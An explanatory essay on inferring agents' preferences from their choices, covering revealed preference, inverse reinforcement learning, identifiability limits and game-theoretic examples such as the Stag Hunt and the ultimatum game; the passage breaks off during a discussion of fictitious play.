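# Inferring agents' preferences from their actions when other agents are present

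## What does it take to infer preferences from actions?

Inferring preferences from actions means working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Economists have done this with consumers since the 1930s, and machine-learning researchers took it up for drivers and robots around 2000. Both fields often need to predict behaviour in situations that have never come up, where a record of past behaviour alone gives little guidance. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that economists cannot tell from past sales alone what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists estimated what Danish car buyers want, then computed what those buyers would do under other taxes. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know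 of uses 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery.

Inferring preferences from actions is already difficult when a single agent chooses alone. It is harder when other agents are present, because an action then also depends on what the agent expects the others to do.

### Revealed preference

An agent's *preferences* are its ranking of outcomes. A *utility function* represents this ranking by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. When choices unfold over time, researchers usually speak of a *reward function* instead. If the numbers represent only a ranking, their order is all that matters, and they do not measure pleasure. For someone who prefers bananas to apples, utilities of 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as utilities of 900 and 3.

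In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without the inner ranking and define preference by choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes him. A shopper who picks an apple when she could have had a pear reveals that she likes the apple at least as well as the pear. Her choices also have to be consistent, so if she ever picks an apple when a pear is on offer, she must never pick only the pear when both are on offer. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

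If her choices from every possible display satisfy the axiom, there is a complete ranking of the fruits, and she always takes the highest-ranked one on offer. When all three fruits are on offer, there may be ties, so she may be willing to take more than one. If she would take the plum, she would also take the pear, because she once took a pear when a plum was on offer. If she would take the pear, she would also take the apple, because she once took an apple when a pear was on offer. The apple is therefore always among the fruits she would take, so it ranks at least as high as the plum.

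The theorem is sound, but applying it takes judgement about what counts as an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices violate the axiom, even though her behaviour is ordinary. Treating "the last apple" and "an apple with an orange left over" as different options removes the violation. But if every change of context creates a new option, no choices can ever contradict each other, and the axiom has no content. Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter to the agent, and the choices alone are not enough to settle that.

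A worse problem is that choices also depend on *beliefs*, the probabilities an agent gives to facts it cannot see. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison when he could still have eloped with her. If choice defines preference, Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd because he did not know she was alive. One can reply that economists use "preference" as a technical term for whatever ranking fits the choices, but Hausman answers that they do not stick to that usage. When shares in private prisons jumped after the 2016 American election, the explanation relied on investors' beliefs about the new government and their preference for higher returns, even though investors cannot directly choose a higher return.

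Hausman seems right about this, and most economists never followed Samuelson all the way. Choices are evidence about preferences, given some assumption about beliefs.

Romeo's example also shows why we need a separate term, *intention*, for the outcome an agent acts to bring about, as distinct from the action's other effects. Romeo's drinking the poison leads Juliet to kill herself when she wakes, but he did not intend her death.

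### Inverse reinforcement learning

A shopper buying fruit makes a single choice, but a driver or a chess player makes a long series of choices. Each one changes what is possible next, and an action may be worth taking only for what it leads to. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the counterpart of revealed preference for such series. It estimates the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could watch a controller run and recover the cost function it minimises. The computer scientists Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms under the present name in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They hoped to find out what natural systems optimise and to let machines pick up skills by watching experts. Economists had meanwhile developed nearly the same mathematics under the name dynamic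 discrete choice.

The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s,a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). A discount factor β between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A *strategy*, which this literature calls a *policy*, is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, possibly at random. The value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards is

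Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V(s′) is the largest Q available in s′. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from the reward to the policy. The inverse problem starts from the policy and looks for the reward.

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. A reward fits if, in every state, taking the observed action and then following the policy yields at least as much reward as taking any other action and then following the policy. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities form a region called the *feasible reward set*, and the true reward lies somewhere in it.

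That set always includes a useless member, which gives every state the same reward and so reduces every inequality to "zero is at least zero". An agent with this reward has no reason to avoid any action, so any behaviour the observer sees is optimal for it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of further experiments removes this solution. They also describe another harmless ambiguity, the choice of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An observer should worry about the remaining case, in which two rewards that really differ both make the observed policy optimal. Watching the same agent in other environments can reduce that ambiguity.

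Ng and Russell's remedy was to select the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, under which all policies perform equally well. However, the rule adds no evidence that the selected reward is the true one.

### What noise adds, and what it leaves open

Real agents do not take the best action every time, and their lapses carry information. Most current methods assume that the agent picks better actions more often, according to the *softmax* rule:

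π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and σ measures the noise. With σ near zero the agent nearly always takes the best action; with a very large σ it might as well roll dice. Economists read the noise as considerations that the agent sees and the observer does not. In machine learning it more often stands for a built-in liking for variety, and Rawat and Rust show that the two readings lead to the same formula. (V then becomes a smoothed version of the maximum.)

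Under this rule, the zero reward no longer explains all behavior, since it predicts that the agent takes all actions equally often. The observer also learns how much better one action is than another: if the agent takes action a three times as often as action b, the Q value of a is higher by σ log 3.

That still does not fix the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a counting argument. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, and 10 remain free. Their theorem describes the free part exactly. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

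r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

produces precisely the observed policy, and v turns out to be the agent's value for each state. Every choice of v gives another reward that fits perfectly. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would fix its value, and by that standard a lone agent's reward is not identifiable, even for an observer who knows p, β and σ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general reason: when two rewards generate the same distribution of data, no method of estimation can tell them apart.

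Behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone likes an action or likes what it leads to. Suppose a woman walks through a park to the station every morning. She may want to catch the train, or she may enjoy the park. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward σ log π(a|s), which explains her behaviour entirely by her liking for the actions themselves. This reward fits her behaviour exactly, but it also predicts that she will keep walking to the station after it has closed, because the consequences of an action never matter under it. This is a serious failure, since the purpose of inferring her preferences was to predict her behaviour in new circumstances.

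Econometricians usually assume that the reward of one action in each state is known, which supplies the missing numbers. In a study of people who read serial fiction in paid instalments, the researchers set the reward for quitting at zero. That may be reasonable for quitting a story, but Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous" in general, because if it is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly and there is no sign in the fit that the estimated rewards are wrong.

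An observer can infer an agent's preferences by making assumptions about its beliefs, or the reverse. Economists who studied professional tennis players took the second approach. They assumed that a server wants only to win the game, which let them estimate what servers believe about their chances with each kind of serve.

### When the agent may be irrational

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent chooses actions based on its reward, whether by optimising exactly or with softmax noise. Neither model describes people, who forget, procrastinate, and will pay a different amount for chocolate after hearing an irrelevant number. An observer who assumes that people choose near-optimally will mistake their habitual errors for preferences.

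Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case where the agent's decision procedure is also unknown. They call this procedure a *planner*, a function that maps a reward function to a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to decompose it into a planner and a reward. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward it receives.

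The same choices can fit opposite accounts of what a person prefers. Suppose someone orders tea whenever the choice is tea or coffee. On one account, she gives tea a utility of 1 and coffee 0, and picks the option with the highest utility. On the other, she gives tea −1 and coffee 0, and picks the option with the lowest utility, which makes her perfectly anti-rational because she always chooses what she likes least. Both accounts predict that she will order tea. They also make the same predictions for every other menu, because minimising the negative of a function is the same as maximising the function. Observing her in more environments therefore can't show which account is right, even though they have opposite implications for what would be good for her.

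A preference for simple explanations cannot distinguish the second account from the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Turning the sensible pair into its opposite only requires adding two minus signs, so the two programs are almost the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some absurd pairs are simpler than the true one. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and a pair such as "no preferences, and this policy regardless" contains hardly anything more. A realistic account of a person must also specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

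This further argument is weaker than the one about minus signs. It depends on which programming language is used to measure complexity, and the claim that realistic accounts are complex is a conjecture in the paper. But the argument about minus signs is enough to show that simplicity isn't a general solution.

People nevertheless infer what others want every day, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which they did not get from observation, such as that others mostly try to get what they want and fail in familiar ways. Softmax choice is one such assumption, stated mathematically. Ruling out the anti-rational tea drinker is another, and hardly anyone would object to it. Disputes arise over finer assumptions about which of a person's regular habits are mistakes.

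### Reading a game

When several agents act at once, each agent's payoff depends on what the others do. Game theorists write small cases as tables. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an ice-cream cart and decide every morning, without consulting each other, whether to take it to the beach or the park. Each cares only about their own takings. In every cell, the first number is Ana's payoff and the second is Ben's.

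| | Ben: beach | Ben: park |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: beach** | 3, 1 | 5, 2 |
| **Ana: park** | 2, 5 | 1, 1 |

Each column fixes Ben's choice, so Ana's best choice is the one with the higher first number in that column. If Ben is at the beach, she gets 3 there and 2 in the park. If Ben is in the park, she gets 5 at the beach and 1 in the park. Each row fixes Ana's choice, so Ben's best choice is the one with the higher second number in that row. If Ana is at the beach, he gets 1 there and 2 in the park. If Ana is in the park, he gets 5 at the beach and 1 in the park. A *best response* is an action that best serves an agent's preferences, given its beliefs about the others. The beach is Ana's best response wherever she thinks Ben will be, while Ben's best response depends on where he thinks Ana will be.

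A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the only equilibrium here, Ana is at the beach and Ben is in the park. In some games the equilibrium strategies are random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can beat any predictable player.

In a Nash equilibrium, agents make no mistakes. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the *quantal response equilibrium* in 1995 to describe noisy agents, who choose better actions more often but not always. In its usual form, each agent follows the softmax rule, with expected payoffs in place of Q, and has correct beliefs about how often the others err. With σ set to 1, Ana goes to the beach about 95 per cent of the time and Ben goes to the park about 68 per cent of the time. Ben's choice is less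 regular because the park is only slightly better for him when Ana is nearly always at the beach. As σ approaches zero, their behaviour approaches the Nash equilibrium.

The table contains preferences that neither player could reveal by choosing. Ben cannot decide where Ana goes, yet the game is undefined until we specify how much he would like her to be in the park. An observer who saw only Ben's cart in the park most mornings might well conclude that he likes the park, but his highest payoff in the table is at the beach, and he stays away from it because he expects Ana to be there.

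## Why do other agents make an action harder to interpret?

Anyone who knew that Ben expects Ana to be at the beach would interpret his trips to the park correctly. But an outside observer seldom knows what an agent expects others to do. She has to infer both the agent's preferences and his expectations from what he does, and a single action is rarely enough to determine both.

### A poker hand

Armstrong makes this point with a poker hand that Xavier O'Rourke devised. The example involves ordinary human motives, so it is harder to dismiss than odd characters such as the anti-rational tea drinker, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem relied on.

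In Texas hold'em, players combine their own hidden cards with face-up cards on the table. Only Alice and Bob are still in the hand. Alice has four tens, and only one pair of hidden cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has just raised. Alice cannot afford to raise again, so she can either call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold (give up the pot).

Alice may think Bob is very unlikely to have the winning pair, since he could have any of a great many pairs. Or she may think he probably has it, because he has bet with great confidence throughout the hand. Her motives are just as uncertain. She may want money, or she may care more about taking Bob home and think he will be more receptive after a win, in which case she wants to lose as much as she can.

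| | Alice thinks Bob has the weaker hand | Alice thinks Bob has the winning hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice wants money** | call | fold |
| **Alice wants Bob to win** | fold | call |

In the bottom row, Alice wants Bob to win. She calls if she thinks he has the better hand, because calling adds her chips to his winnings. If she thinks he has the weaker hand, she folds to give him a pot he would otherwise lose.

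Some invented numbers show how much the observer learns. Let the pot hold 100 chips, let calling cost 50, and let q be the probability Alice gives to Bob having the winning pair. Compared with folding, calling brings her on average

100(1 − q) − 50q = 100 − 150q

chips, which is positive when q is below 2/3. So if she calls, either she wants money and q is below 2/3, or she wants to lose and q is above 2/3. The observer has excluded half of the combinations, which is real information. Yet she has not excluded either motive, and she has learned nothing about q taken alone. If she found out q some other way, the call would tell her the motive at once.

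The assumption that people mostly try to get what they want rules out the tea drinker, but it doesn't help us distinguish between the two versions of Alice, because both are perfectly rational.

Armstrong argues that watching Alice for longer may not reveal her motive, because her other behaviour could be the same under both motives. If she flirts with Bob after the game, she may be a money-lover taking a consolation prize. If she played hard for money earlier in the evening, she may have reasoned that Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent more than a weak one. Asking her is no more reliable, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about sex and poker. She might lie about whom she fancies or how she reads an opponent, or tell the truth as a double bluff. Giving her more options, such as a further raise, would separate the four combinations better. But it would also introduce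 new possibilities, such as a raise meant to frighten Bob into folding, and new beliefs about how he would react.

These answers show that more evidence can fail to reveal Alice's preferences, but not that it must. Armstrong concedes this, and at one point claims only that the observer could not tell the cases apart with much confidence. Alice's record at tables without Bob would help by showing how she treats confident opponents when there is nobody to charm. But to use it, the observer has to assume that Alice reads Bob as she reads everyone else.

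### The Stag Hunt

Alice is unsure about cards that Bob already holds. In many situations, an agent is instead unsure what another agent will do, and that other agent may be just as unsure about her.

The standard illustration is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters, here Carla and Dan, decide separately what to hunt. It takes both of them to catch a stag, while either can catch a hare alone. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs, with Carla's first in each cell:

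| | Dan: stag | Dan: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Carla: stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Carla: hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Both hunters like the joint stag hunt best. It is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by leaving the other to hunt alone. But hunting hares separately is an equilibrium too, because a lone stag hunter ends up with −1.2. Let p be the probability Carla gives to Dan going for the stag. Hunting stag is then worth, on average,

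p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1.2) = 2.2p − 1.2,

and hunting hare is worth 0. Stag is better only if p is above 1.2/2.2, which is 6/11 or about 0.55. If Carla thinks Dan is as likely to do one thing as the other, her best response is to hunt hare, even though she would much rather be out with him after the stag.

An observer who sees Carla with a hare therefore cannot conclude that she dislikes hunting with Dan. If the observer knows the payoffs, he can conclude only that her p is at most 6/11. Usually the observer does not know the payoffs either. If Carla values a successful joint hunt at u and the other payoffs stay the same, she hunts stag only if p is above 1.2/(u + 1.2). If u is 10, she would love to hunt with Dan, but she hunts hare if she thinks he has only a one in ten chance of turning up. If u is 0.1, she hardly cares about hunting with him, and she hunts hare even if she is 90 per cent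 sure he will come. If she can't stand Dan's company and u is below zero, she hunts hare whatever she expects him to do.

Hunting the stag is more informative about Carla's preferences. It exposes her to a loss, and no belief about Dan makes that risk worthwhile unless she puts some positive value on the joint hunt. If she goes, the observer learns that u is above zero, provided the observer is right that a failed stag hunt is worse than a hare. A safe action fits many preferences because it can make sense under many different beliefs about the other agent.

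Dan is in the same position as Carla, so her p should depend on what she thinks he expects of her. Two people who both want the stag can each go for hares because each doubts that the other will hunt it. If each then takes the other's choice of hare as a sign that the other doesn't want the stag, both become more doubtful. The misreading would hurt them as well as embarrass an outside observer.

Dafoe and colleagues describe another small game, in which only one player has this difficulty. Two researchers, Kim and Lee, each choose between problem C and problem D. Kim wants to work on C, preferably with Lee. Lee is happy with either problem as long as they work together, which gives Lee a payoff of 1. If they end up apart, Lee gets −0.1 from working on C and 0 from working on D. Lee should therefore choose C only if the probability that Kim will choose C is above 11/21, or about 0.52. Without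 knowing Kim's tastes, Lee may choose D and lose a collaboration that both of them wanted. Lee's colleagues would probably assume that Lee found D more interesting.

Kim's payoffs make C the better choice whatever Lee does, but her action alone doesn't reveal this preference. An agent like Lee, who has no favourite problem, would also choose C if they expected to find company there. Someone who saw only the action could not tell whether it depended entirely on beliefs about others or not at all.

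### When more data do not help

The observer has had little evidence so far, but even hundreds of observations of the same agent might not show which explanation is right. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton constructs a case in which the observer can never tell the explanations apart, and works out the consequences of confusing them.

The case is a version of the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share s of a pot of money, whose size we can set to 1. If the responder accepts, they divide the pot that way, and otherwise neither gets anything. Responders who cared only about the money from this offer would accept any positive amount, but real people often refuse low offers.

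Clifton considers two reasons why a responder might refuse an unfair offer. The first is that the responder may dislike unfair treatment as such, or have a standing commitment never to give in to it. The second is concern for reputation, since the responder may expect to meet this proposer or an onlooker again and refuse now so that they offer more later. The first reason is a preference, while the second is mostly a belief about how other people will react.

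In the model, any offer below 0.4 is unfair. Let F be the amount by which accepting an unfair offer hurts the responder, and let I be what the responder expects to gain in future by refusing one. For an unfair offer s,

value of accepting = s − F,

value of refusing = I.

The responder accepts an offer below 0.4 if s is greater than F + I, and accepts any offer of 0.4 or more regardless of F and I.

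A responder who mainly dislikes unfairness (F = 0.15, I = 0.05) and one who mainly cares about reputation (F = 0.05, I = 0.15) both have F + I = 0.2, so both refuse offers below 0.2 and accept offers above it. For the first responder, accepting an offer of 0.1 is worth −0.05 and refusing it is worth 0.05. For the second, accepting is worth 0.05 and refusing 0.15. Refusing is better by 0.1 for both.

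For both responders, the difference between accepting and refusing is also s − 0.2 for every other unfair offer. Under the softmax rule, they would therefore make the same mistakes equally often, so their mistakes would not help tell them apart either.

An observer who reasons by Bayes' rule starts with a prior, a probability for each explanation before seeing any data. She then multiplies the odds between the explanations by the ratio of how probable each makes what she sees. The responder's behaviour is always equally probable under both explanations, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If she began 90 per cent sure that the responder was building a reputation, she will still be 90 per cent sure after a million games.

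### What a wrong guess costs

This would not matter if the observer only had to predict more games of the same kind. But Clifton supposes that the observer becomes the proposer in a final game that both sides know is a one-off. The response can't influence later games, so I drops out and the responder accepts any unfair offer above F. The responder who dislikes unfairness now accepts only unfair offers above 0.15, while the reputation-builder accepts any above 0.05.

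Only two offers are worth considering. An offer just above 0.15 is certain to succeed and leaves the proposer about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 leaves her about 0.95, but only if the responder is a reputation-builder. Anything in between costs more than 0.05 and persuades nobody new. If p is now her probability that the responder is a reputation-builder, the low offer is worth 0.95p on average. It beats the safe offer when

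0.95p > 0.85, that is, when p > 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.89.

If the proposer thinks the responder will accept an offer of 0.05 with probability p = 0.5, her expected payoff from that offer is 0.475, so she offers 0.15 and keeps 0.85 instead. At p = 0.9, the expected payoff from the low offer rises to 0.855, so she offers 0.05. If the responder in fact dislikes unfairness, the responder refuses and both get nothing. If she had known this, she would have offered 0.15 and kept 0.85.

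Clifton acknowledges biasing the example by choosing a prior that puts so much weight on the wrong explanation. Given that prior, the proposer's offer is reasonable. If nine in ten responders really were reputation-builders, it would gain her on average only 0.005 of the pot more than the safe offer, and one bargain in ten would fail. The concern is that her prior of 0.9 may have had no particular basis, and that her long experience of the responder never tested it.

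The flip point also falls as the two explanations' predictions for the new situation get further apart, so it takes less misplaced confidence to make the bargain fail. If the low threshold stays at 0.05 and the high one rises to 0.35, with F + I now 0.4 for both responders, the same calculation puts the flip point at 0.65/0.95, or about 0.68.

The proposer could settle the question by watching the responder receive an offer of 0.1 in a game that both players knew to be a one-off. A refusal would point to dislike of unfairness, and an acceptance to reputation. F and I are therefore unidentifiable from one sort of game, but a single observation from another sort is enough to tell the two explanations apart. Laboratory ultimatum games are anonymous for this reason. Outside the laboratory, the game that would provide the evidence may be the one with the highest stakes. Clifton's opening example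 is a person who mistakes a serious nuclear threat for a bluff.

Clifton expects such confusions to be worse among interacting agents than in the usual case of one person and one observer, mainly because there is more to be uncertain about. For example, under *level-k reasoning*, a level-1 agent responds to naive players, a level-2 agent responds to level-1 players, and so on. An observer who does not know an agent's level must consider a separate explanation for each possible level. With three or more agents, she must also consider what each agent thinks the others think. Agents also sometimes have reasons to hide what they want.

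For artificial agents that have to bargain, Clifton suggests choosing their priors carefully and making sure they weigh all the explanations that fit, instead of settling on one. The second suggestion helps only to a limited extent. The proposer in the example weighed both explanations correctly and still made the losing offer. Weighing both did protect her when p was between 0.5 and 0.89, where betting on the more likely explanation would have led her to make that offer. Otherwise, the outcome depended on her prior.

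### Could choices define preferences after all?

A follower of Samuelson might say that these puzzles come from looking for preferences separate from the choices. If "preferring" an option just means choosing it, the responder who refuses 0.1 prefers refusing, and there is nothing more to find out.

The economist Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, thought this too easy. Once the theorist defines utility by choice, anyone who chooses consistently maximises her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen calls this an "enchanted world of definitions", and points out that it explains behaviour by preferences while defining preferences by behaviour. He grants that the theory has some content, because people could turn out to choose inconsistently. But that is hard to test. Someone who picks x on Monday and y on Tuesday may be inconsistent, or she may like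 variety, or her tastes may have changed. (If other people are involved, she may also have changed her mind about what they will do.)

Sen's main complaint is that the approach presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because choices are not the only evidence about preferences, and too much because a choice can be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one. Clifton's responder illustrates the second problem, since a refusal mixes F and I in unknown proportions.

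In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and that attempts to apply it to games make the reason especially clear. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so with suitable beliefs, any set of choices is compatible with any set of preferences. Hausman does not deny that choices are informative once the beliefs are known, but he says this is the ordinary inference everyone makes about friends and colleagues, and it does not support the idea that choice defines preference.

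Even knowing an agent's beliefs may not be enough to infer her preferences from her choice. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes an investor who wants the highest return, believes that soybean funds offer it, and buys a different fund by mistake or in a fit of emotion. An observer who knew her belief and saw her purchase would wrongly conclude that she prefers lower returns. If the purchase is instead taken to show what she "really" believed, Berneman notes, then nobody could establish her beliefs before seeing her choose, and so nobody could hold them fixed to infer her preferences.

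The game theorist Ken Binmore has defended the revealed-preference reading for games in particular. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, sets out the defence before attacking it. It concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players, Adam and Eve, each choose between a cooperative action, Dove, and a selfish one, Hawk:

| | Eve: Dove | Eve: Hawk |
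|---|---|---|
| **Adam: Dove** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Adam: Hawk** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Binmore would ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. If the answer is Hawk, we write a larger number for Adam in the bottom-left cell than in the top-left one. We fill in the right-hand column the same way, by asking what he would do if he knew that she had chosen Hawk. Because the numbers record Adam's choices, on this view it is nonsense to say that he chooses Hawk because its payoff is higher. If he would choose Hawk in both cases, consistency requires him to choose it when he does not know what Eve has done.

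This version of the idea is the most attractive because it removes uncertainty about the other player's move. Lehtinen objects that it also removes the game, since a player who knows the other's move faces a one-person decision. In the actual game, Adam chooses between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. If he believes the other player will choose Dove with probability p, Hawk is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2 to him and Dove is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Hawk is better by 1 whatever p is. These particular payoffs make his beliefs irrelevant to his choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in most games beliefs do affect the choice.

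An observer who sees Adam play Hawk also cannot tell that he is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If Adam valued mutual Dove at 5 instead of 3, he would want to return Eve's cooperation, and Dove would be his best response if p, the probability that Eve plays Dove, were above one half. But if he thought p was 0.3, he would play Hawk, just as the selfish Adam does.

Lehtinen gives another example in which an observer who takes a choice at face value would infer the opposite of the real preference. One player goes left or right, and the other sees this move and then picks the outcome.

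| Moves | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then A | 2 | 4 |
| Left, then D | 0 | 3 |
| Right, then B | 3 | 2 |
| Right, then C | 0 | 3 |

The first player likes B best. But if it goes right, the second player will pick C over B, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. The first player foresees this and goes left, and the second player, who never gets to choose between A and B, picks A. If we defined the first player's preferences by its move, we would wrongly conclude that it prefers A to B.

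In this example, an experimenter could take the first player aside and offer a choice between A and B. Lehtinen borrows from Hausman a case where even that is impossible. Darcy can propose to Elizabeth or keep quiet. He would most like her to accept and least like her to refuse, with silence in between. He knows she would rather refuse, so he keeps quiet. No experimenter can offer Darcy a choice between "Elizabeth accepts" and "Elizabeth refuses", because an acceptance that Darcy had chosen would not be Elizabeth's. Yet his preference between them is the reason for his silence. We can still say what he would choose if her answer were up to him. Lehtinen does not object to defining payoffs by such hypothetical choices, but nobody has observed them, and the supposed advantage of choices over preferences was that choices can be observed.

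Strategies are as hard to observe as preferences. A strategy specifies what an agent would do in every situation that might arise, but play reaches only a few of them. In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's move may depend on everything the partner has done so far. The player might have to act after any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible histories of the partner's moves, but only ten of them occur in any one match. A player who always cooperates and a player who cooperates until the partner defects behave identically as long as the partner never defects. Dafoe and colleagues consider it generally implausible that anyone could learn a strategy well enough from behaviour alone, and recommend trying to understand its causes, including the agent's preferences and beliefs.

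### The best defence of revealed preference

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes a good deal to these critics but argues that the theory survives. Thoma thinks economists must account for an agent's beliefs when they describe the options she is choosing between, but can then still treat preference as a pattern in behaviour, without committing to any view about what goes on in her head.

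A description of the agent's options must match what she believes about her actions and their consequences, and it must include any feature that would affect her choice if she thought it was present. For Erna, the polite dinner guest, the second requirement would make "the last apple" a separate option. This position appeals to economists, who mostly have data on choices and would rather not commit to a psychological theory.

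Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that the second rule relies on preferences without saying so. The obvious reason a feature makes a difference to an agent's choice is that she cares about it, so anyone who follows the rule is collecting information about what motivates her. Beck also doubts that patterns in behaviour are enough for prediction, and adapts an example of Thoma's about a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, to calm her nerves. If we see her only on ordinary days, "she always prefers coffee" fits everything we have observed but wrongly predicts that she will drink coffee before her next important meeting.

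Beck's first argument is less decisive for someone who only wants to interpret behaviour, because Thoma and the critics agree on what that person needs to know. Before applying Thoma's rules to Alice, an interpreter must know whether she sees her options as "call a probable bluff" or "call a probable straight flush". On both Thoma's account and Hausman's, her call reveals her motive if, and only if, the interpreter knows this. The interpreter can't work out her beliefs from her behaviour alone because, as Beck notes, that requires already knowing her preferences.

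The left-or-right game can be solved by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back from there. But Binmore acknowledges that in any finite game where players move in turn and see every earlier move, any behaviour fits backward induction if the theorist may choose the payoffs afterwards. Lehtinen concludes that researchers can assume that players reason as the theory prescribes and use their moves to infer the payoffs, or take the payoffs as known and test the reasoning, but they cannot do both with the same moves.

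## Did the agent anticipate others or drop a failed strategy?

A change of action seems more informative than a steady habit, because something must have prompted it. But the change often comes right after a bad result, and its timing then doesn't show whether the agent was anticipating others. The agent may have dropped a failed strategy without thinking about other agents, or it may have learned something about its partner from the result and acted on a prediction.

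### After a failed hunt

Suppose Carla and Dan now hunt every day, with the same payoffs as before: 1 each for a joint stag hunt, −1.2 for hunting stag alone, and 0 for hunting hares. On Monday Carla hunts stag, Dan hunts hares, and she gets −1.2. On Tuesday she hunts hares.

She may be avoiding stag because it went badly. She may instead expect Dan to let her down again, because she now puts his reliability below 6/11, the point at which hunting stag stops being worth the risk. Or she may no longer want to hunt with him, perhaps because she spent a cold day alone in the forest. Under all three explanations, she would hunt hares on Tuesday.

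Later events could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose Carla learns that Dan has committed himself to hunting stag by selling his hare traps. Or suppose she learns no such thing, but she and Dan happen to hunt together once and catch a stag.

| Why Carla switched to hares | After learning that Dan is committed to stag | After one successful joint hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag paid badly** | stays with hares | more willing to hunt stag |
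| **She predicted Dan would fail again** | returns to stag | more willing to hunt stag |
| **She no longer wants the joint hunt** | stays with hares | stays with hares |

If Carla goes only by the payoffs she has received, the sale of the traps won't change her choice, because it hasn't affected any of those payoffs. If she was acting on a prediction about Dan, the sale changes that prediction and therefore her choice. Together, the two events distinguish all three explanations, which neither event does alone.

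This works less well if Carla's wish to hunt with Dan has weakened but not disappeared. Suppose her value for a joint hunt fell from 1 to 0.2 on Monday, while she still thought he was 70 per cent reliable. At the new value she needs to be about 86 per cent sure of him, so she switches to hares. The sale of the traps makes her certain of him, and she returns to stag. An observer would conclude that she was anticipating Dan's behaviour. The observer would be right that she takes his behaviour into account, but would miss that her preference changed on Monday.

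Carla also has to believe the commitment. This is fairly easy to arrange in the Stag Hunt, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that even an announcement can be enough. If Dan says he will hunt stag and thinks Carla believes him, he expects her to hunt stag too, so his best choice is to keep his word.

### Learning from payoffs and learning about partners

Economists have turned the first two explanations into exact rules. In their usage, an agent that uses *reinforcement learning* in a game keeps a score for each action, adjusts it by the payoffs from that action, and chooses high-scoring actions more often. The agent does not need to know that other players exist.

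*Fictitious play* is the classic rule for an agent that does form beliefs about others. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace it to Brown (1951). Each player assumes the other will choose each action as often as they have in the past, and plays a best response. If Dan has hunted stag on six days out of ten, Carla assumes he will hunt stag tomorrow with probability 0.6. That is above 6/11, so she hunts stag.

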